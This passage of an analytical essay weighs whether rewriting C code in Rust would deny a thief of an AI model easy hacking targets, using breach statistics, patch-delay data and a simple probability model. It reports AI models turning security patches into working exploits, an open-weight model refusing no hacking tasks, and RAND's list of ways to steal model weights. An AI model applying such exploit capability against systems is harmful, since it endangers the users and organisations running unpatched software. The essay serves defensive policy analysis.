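But tagging doesn't catch an overflow within a single block, because the overflow never crosses a boundary between tags. If the login program stored the password buffer and `success` in one structure, both would have the same tag and the ninth letter would still let the user in. Safe Rust would stop this overflow because it checks the length of the buffer itself. Tagging also leaves the faulty code in place, so an attacker who can't take control may still be able to crash the program.

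CHERI is a more thorough design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI. It replaces ordinary pointers with larger ones that record which memory a program may reach and what it may do there. The processor checks every access and prevents programs from forging pointers, so the protection doesn't depend on an attacker guessing the wrong tag. Programmers can usually recompile old C with fairly few changes. Catching use-after-free errors takes extra software to find and disable old pointers.

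In *Memory Safety at Scale*, a talk at a CHERI conference, Google engineer Rebert (2026) makes a good case for hardware protection even after what he calls "the big rewrite". A JavaScript engine turns scripts into machine code while it runs, and a mistake in that step can produce code that corrupts memory, whatever language the engine is written in. Operating systems and firmware must deal with hardware that doesn't follow a language's rules. Rebert also expects parts of the kernel and many open-source libraries to remain in C and C++.

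The main objection to tagging and CHERI is that new chips take a long time to replace old ones. Wallach asks what to do about "all the legacy computers in the world", and neither can help those. Tagging will reach more people as they buy new phones and laptops, but computers in factories and power stations may stay in use for decades. CHERI is further away, because most manufacturers don't yet sell processors that support it.

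Migration has a similar problem with old equipment. IFP lists Dnsmasq, a C program that runs on many home routers and has one main maintainer. A flaw found in 2017 let attackers run their own code on affected routers. A Rust version could protect routers already in people's homes, but only if each manufacturer released an update and the owners installed it. Once a manufacturer has stopped supporting a router, neither a patch nor a rewrite will reach it, and the owner has to buy a new one.

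## Would migration leave a stolen AI model with fewer easy targets?

Migration would probably leave a thief with fewer easy targets in programs that developers have migrated and users have updated. It would help much less on machines that rarely get updates, and the thief could still use the model to find logic flaws or trick employees. The case for migration as a defence against a stolen model depends on five claims:

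1. The thief would use the model to look for memory flaws.
2. Migrated code has almost none.
3. The new code reaches the machines that matter.
4. It reaches them before the thief attacks.
5. The thief's other ways in cost more.

There is good evidence that Rust code has few memory flaws, although an AI translation may contain more unsafe sections than code people originally wrote in Rust. The evidence for the other claims is weaker.

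### Why a few missed flaws matter so much

Suppose a program has n flaws that an attacker could exploit, and defenders find and fix each one in time with probability p. The attacker needs only one that they missed. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − pⁿ

If a program has 20 flaws and each has a 95% chance of being fixed, the chance that at least one goes unfixed is 64%. If translating the program into Rust removes 14 memory flaws (70% of the total, the share that Microsoft and Google found in their own products), six flaws are left and the chance falls to 26%. If only three of the 20 were memory flaws, close to the share that Stenberg found in curl, 17 would be left and the chance would still be 58%.

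| Chance of fixing each flaw in time | At least one of 20 survives | After removing 3 | After removing 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 16% | 6% |
| 95% | 64% | 58% | 26% |
| 80% | 99% | 98% | 74% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 98% |

Migration makes the biggest difference where defenders catch most flaws but not all. If they miss half, the six that remain are plenty for an attacker.

Better patching could achieve the same result. Raising the chance of fixing each of the 20 flaws from 95% to 98.5% lowers the risk about as much as removing 14 of them. Some projects may manage this with AI. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. A library with one volunteer maintainer would struggle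 to fix a tenth as many.

The model assumes that translation adds no flaws. If it removed 14 and added three, nine would remain and the chance would be 37%.

It also assumes that each flaw is fixed or left open independently of the others, which is less realistic. A hospital that never updates its software leaves every flaw open. In the extreme case, a machine's owner installs either every fix (with probability 95%) or none. An attacker then has a 5% chance of finding a way in, whether the program started with 20 flaws or six. Migration would lower that chance only if it removed every flaw.

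### How intruders get in

Software flaws have become the most common way into an organisation, but most break-ins still begin in some other way. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of the data breaches in its annual study began with an exploited vulnerability, and that vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. The share for vulnerabilities was 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

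Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, identified how the intruder first got in for many of its 2025 cases:

| First way in | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a software vulnerability | 32% |
| Phishing by voice call | 11% |
| Access left by an earlier intruder | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% |
| Compromised or malicious websites | 8% |
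| Phishing by email | 6% |
| Insiders | 6% |
| A compromised supplier or partner | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

Only the first row includes memory flaws. If these flaws made up 70% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, they would account for about 22% of the break-ins. If their share were the same as in curl, they would account for less than 6%.

The three vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's cases were not memory flaws. One let anyone upload files to SAP's NetWeaver business software, and another let attackers bypass the login checks in Oracle's E-Business Suite. The third, in Microsoft's SharePoint, let an attacker run code by sending data that the server unpacked without checking. The affected parts of these products run on Java or Microsoft's .NET, which are already memory-safe.

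Memory flaws appear more important in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities than in Mandiant's data, and they rank much higher in the catalogue than in general lists of weaknesses. The two sources may differ because the catalogue lists each vulnerability once, while in Mandiant's data a single flaw in popular business software can account for many break-ins. Mandiant's list of attack campaigns also includes one that exploited CVE-2025-22457, a buffer overflow in Ivanti's remote-access equipment. Mandiant links the group responsible to China, and a government like China's could plausibly try to steal an AI model.

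These figures describe attackers who mostly worked without strong AI. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Turning a memory flaw into a working attack used to take rare expertise, so most criminals had good reason to choose easier methods.

Anthropic reports that the difficulty of turning memory flaws into working attacks has largely disappeared. Its researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model worked backwards from eight of them to attacks that ran code. It did the same for eight of 21 Windows kernel patches, without the source code. Each of the Windows attacks gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Memory flaws could therefore make up a larger share of future break-ins than of past ones.

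A thief would also have a practical reason to look for memory flaws, because a crash makes them easier to confirm than logic flaws.

### A flaw that nobody thought worth fixing

A security emergency in PHP in October 2026 supports the case for migration. A large share of the world's websites use PHP, and its interpreter is written in C. One of two critical flaws in the interpreter was triggered when a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the interpreter could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted memory. An attacker without an account could use this to run code on the server.

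An audit found the flaw in 2024. Silcock (2026) explains in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that the developers had bigger concerns, couldn't agree on a fix and didn't see how anyone could turn the flaw into an attack. Two security teams did so in 2026 with the help of AI models.

Translating the code into safe Rust would probably have removed this flaw without anyone having to judge how dangerous it was. AI makes such judgements unreliable, because a flaw that no human expert can exploit this year may be easy for next year's models to exploit. That is a better reason to migrate old C code than the number of break-ins that memory flaws caused in 2025.

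### Would the thief's other options cost more?

IFP concedes that attackers will turn to other methods as memory flaws become rarer. Migration would still help defenders if those methods were harder. A memory flaw in a widely used library may let an attacker into thousands of organisations without anyone clicking a link or answering the phone. To trick employees, an attacker has to approach each organisation separately, and any employee may report the attempt.

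But a stolen model would make those methods easier too. Mandiant says attackers already use language models to build rapport with their targets instead of sending the same email to everyone. A thief could run thousands of such conversations at once, with no developer watching for misuse.

Logic flaws can be as convenient for an attacker as memory flaws. In September 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage their code, one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). The flaw let anyone read files on the server without logging in, because GitLab didn't properly restrict which file a request could name, a mistake Rust's compiler wouldn't have prevented.

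Nobody knows how much more an attacker would have to spend on average after a large migration. The extra cost is probably highest for programs such as video decoders and network services written in C, where most of the easily exploited flaws involve memory. Migrating web software from Java or Python to Rust would make little difference.

### Getting the new code onto old machines

A thief can attack only the software that people are running. Organisations take a median of 43 days to fully patch a vulnerability that attackers are known to be exploiting, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to Hive Security (2026), a blog that summarises Verizon's data. They completely fixed only 26% of such vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38%. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* reports that the number of urgent patches has also risen sharply.

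Attackers can be much faster. *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that CISA gave US government agencies three days to patch one GitLab flaw of the highest severity. At least four groups exploited the SAP flaw before SAP released a patch, and Mandiant tracked six more that exploited it afterwards.

Some machines can't get a patch at all. On 20 October 2026, the security company Mallory counted about 884,000 internet-facing machines that reported running PHP 8.1 or older, or 59% of the machines that reported a version. PHP's developers no longer fix those versions, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). The count doesn't show how many machines were vulnerable, and some may have received fixes from another supplier. But owners who haven't moved to a supported version of PHP are unlikely to install a version rewritten in Rust.

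Even careful administrators can miss part of an update. When somebody tried to break into Alpine Linux's GitLab server, its administrators found that upgrading GitLab had not been enough. The flaw was in Ruby, the language GitLab runs on, and their copy of Ruby was still vulnerable (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026). A Rust replacement for a C library would face the same problem, because many programs include their own copy of the C library.

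In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread through a memory flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office later found that it disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. A memory-safe version of the faulty code would have stopped WannaCry, but only on machines whose owners had installed it.

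Hospitals often have to wait for the manufacturer to update a scanner or an infusion pump. A power or water company may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a controller. For such equipment, a complete rewrite is harder to justify than a small patch, because the owner or manufacturer has to test much more. Rewritten code may therefore arrive last on the machines where an attack would do the most harm.

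A new Rust version could put people who stay on the C version in more danger. An attacker could feed the same inputs to both and look for ones where the Rust version stops with an error and the C version keeps running. Google's testing of its Rust GIF decoder against the C original exposed a write outside the program's memory in this way. An ordinary patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, but a translation could reveal many at once.

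In the long run, though, migration should reduce the number of emergency patches. Each memory flaw that developers remove before anyone finds it is one less patch for hospitals to rush to install and for attackers to study. If attackers could turn 44% of patches into working attacks, as Mythos Preview did with Firefox's, 14 separate patches for memory flaws would give them about six attacks to use on anyone slow to update.

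### A lead of six or seven months

Attackers may not need to steal a model, because anyone can download and run an open-weight one. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

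The gap seems to be shrinking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two slightly older open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. One of them, GLM-5.2, was still significantly less capable than the strongest American models, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

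Open-weight models also give attackers the freedom that makes a stolen model attractive. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But the company can't control what people do with the weights once they've downloaded them.

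GLM-5.3 is already capable enough to do harm. Firefox's developers publish the source code of a security fix before most users receive the update that contains it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model studied such fixes for six Firefox releases and produced a working attack on each release for about $1,000. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such attack, which let the attacker copy files from a user's computer if the user just visited a website.

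A thief who took a newly released model would therefore be about half a year ahead of people who use free ones. The lead would be longer for a model that its developer had not yet released. Large migrations take much longer. Android's developers needed six years to bring the share of memory flaws below 20%, and IFP planned its project to last up to five years. If defenders started migrating only after learning of a theft, they would finish most of the work after the thief had lost this advantage.

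Migrating a single program can be faster. Agents translated Bun in 11 days, and users had a stable version 14 weeks after the merge. A team with good tests and willing maintainers could migrate a program of that size within the thief's lead, at least for users who update promptly.

The spread of open-weight models makes theft a weaker reason to migrate, but it strengthens the overall case for migration. Attackers in 2030 will be able to use any model they can download by then against the C code still running, whether or not anyone has stolen a model. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

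Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks people have exaggerated what a leak would do. He argues that if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, attacks would have increased but not become a different kind of threat. His evidence is that GLM-5.3 reached about the same level, and little had visibly changed a month after its release. He became less sure after the PHP and GitLab flaws in October but still largely holds this view.

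But a month without reported attacks is weak evidence. In Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. If a government had used such a model to spy, the victims might not know until the following year. Lambert's stronger argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Somebody still has to get the victim to the malicious website, move through the network and take something of value.

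### Migrating code or guarding the weights

The obvious alternative is to prevent the theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribing or threatening staff, and getting physical access to the machines. The report defines five levels of security, and only the highest is meant to stop most high-priority operations by the most capable governments. Reaching that level would take years of investment and probably government help.

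RAND recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people use them, and restricting how much data can leave the machines that hold them. These measures protect against every use of a stolen model, while migration helps only against hacking that exploits memory flaws. Migration would not stop a thief from using the model to help design a biological weapon, write propaganda, run scams or train a competing model.

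Guarding the weights has limits too. A company can't take a model back once a thief has copied it, and its security doesn't stop anyone from misusing models that other companies give away. Migration still helps after a theft, and it also protects people from attackers who don't use AI.

It is hard to say whether migration would cost less than the security measures in RAND's report, because the report doesn't give a total price for them. At IFP's rate of about a dollar a line, migrating the critical open-source projects that CISA and its partners surveyed in 2024 would cost roughly $105 million, counting the Linux kernel only once. But most of that code belongs to a few enormous programs, which would probably cost more per line than the small libraries IFP has in mind. At the same rate, the billion lines of C and C++ that Microsoft may own would cost another $1 billion.

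Supporters of migration could fairly argue that it is cheap. A hundred million dollars is a small sum for a government, and the work would pay for itself if it prevented another Heartbleed. A safer parser protects everyone who installs it, whereas spending the same money on guarding weights would protect only one company's models, and only until someone found another way in. The parser would also be worth having even if nobody ever stole a model. This argument is strongest for small, neglected libraries that read data from untrusted sources and reach users through automatic updates.

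The two costs are hard to compare because they buy different results. Spending a hundred million dollars on migration would reduce memory flaws in some programs several years from now, while good security at an AI company could keep a thief from getting the model at all. If the aim is only to reduce successful hacking soon, installing existing patches on more machines would probably do more per dollar. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, argues that AI can now find and fix flaws quickly enough, and that the hard part is deploying the fixes. Programs rewritten in Rust also have to be deployed, so they face the same bottleneck.

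Some of the 38 routes to stealing model weights in RAND's list exploit flaws in ordinary software, such as the operating systems and network equipment software around the machines that store the model. If a company that holds valuable weights moved the most exposed of that code to Rust, the theft itself would be harder. The company controls these machines, so it could install the new version itself and avoid the delays that slow updates to hospitals and home routers.
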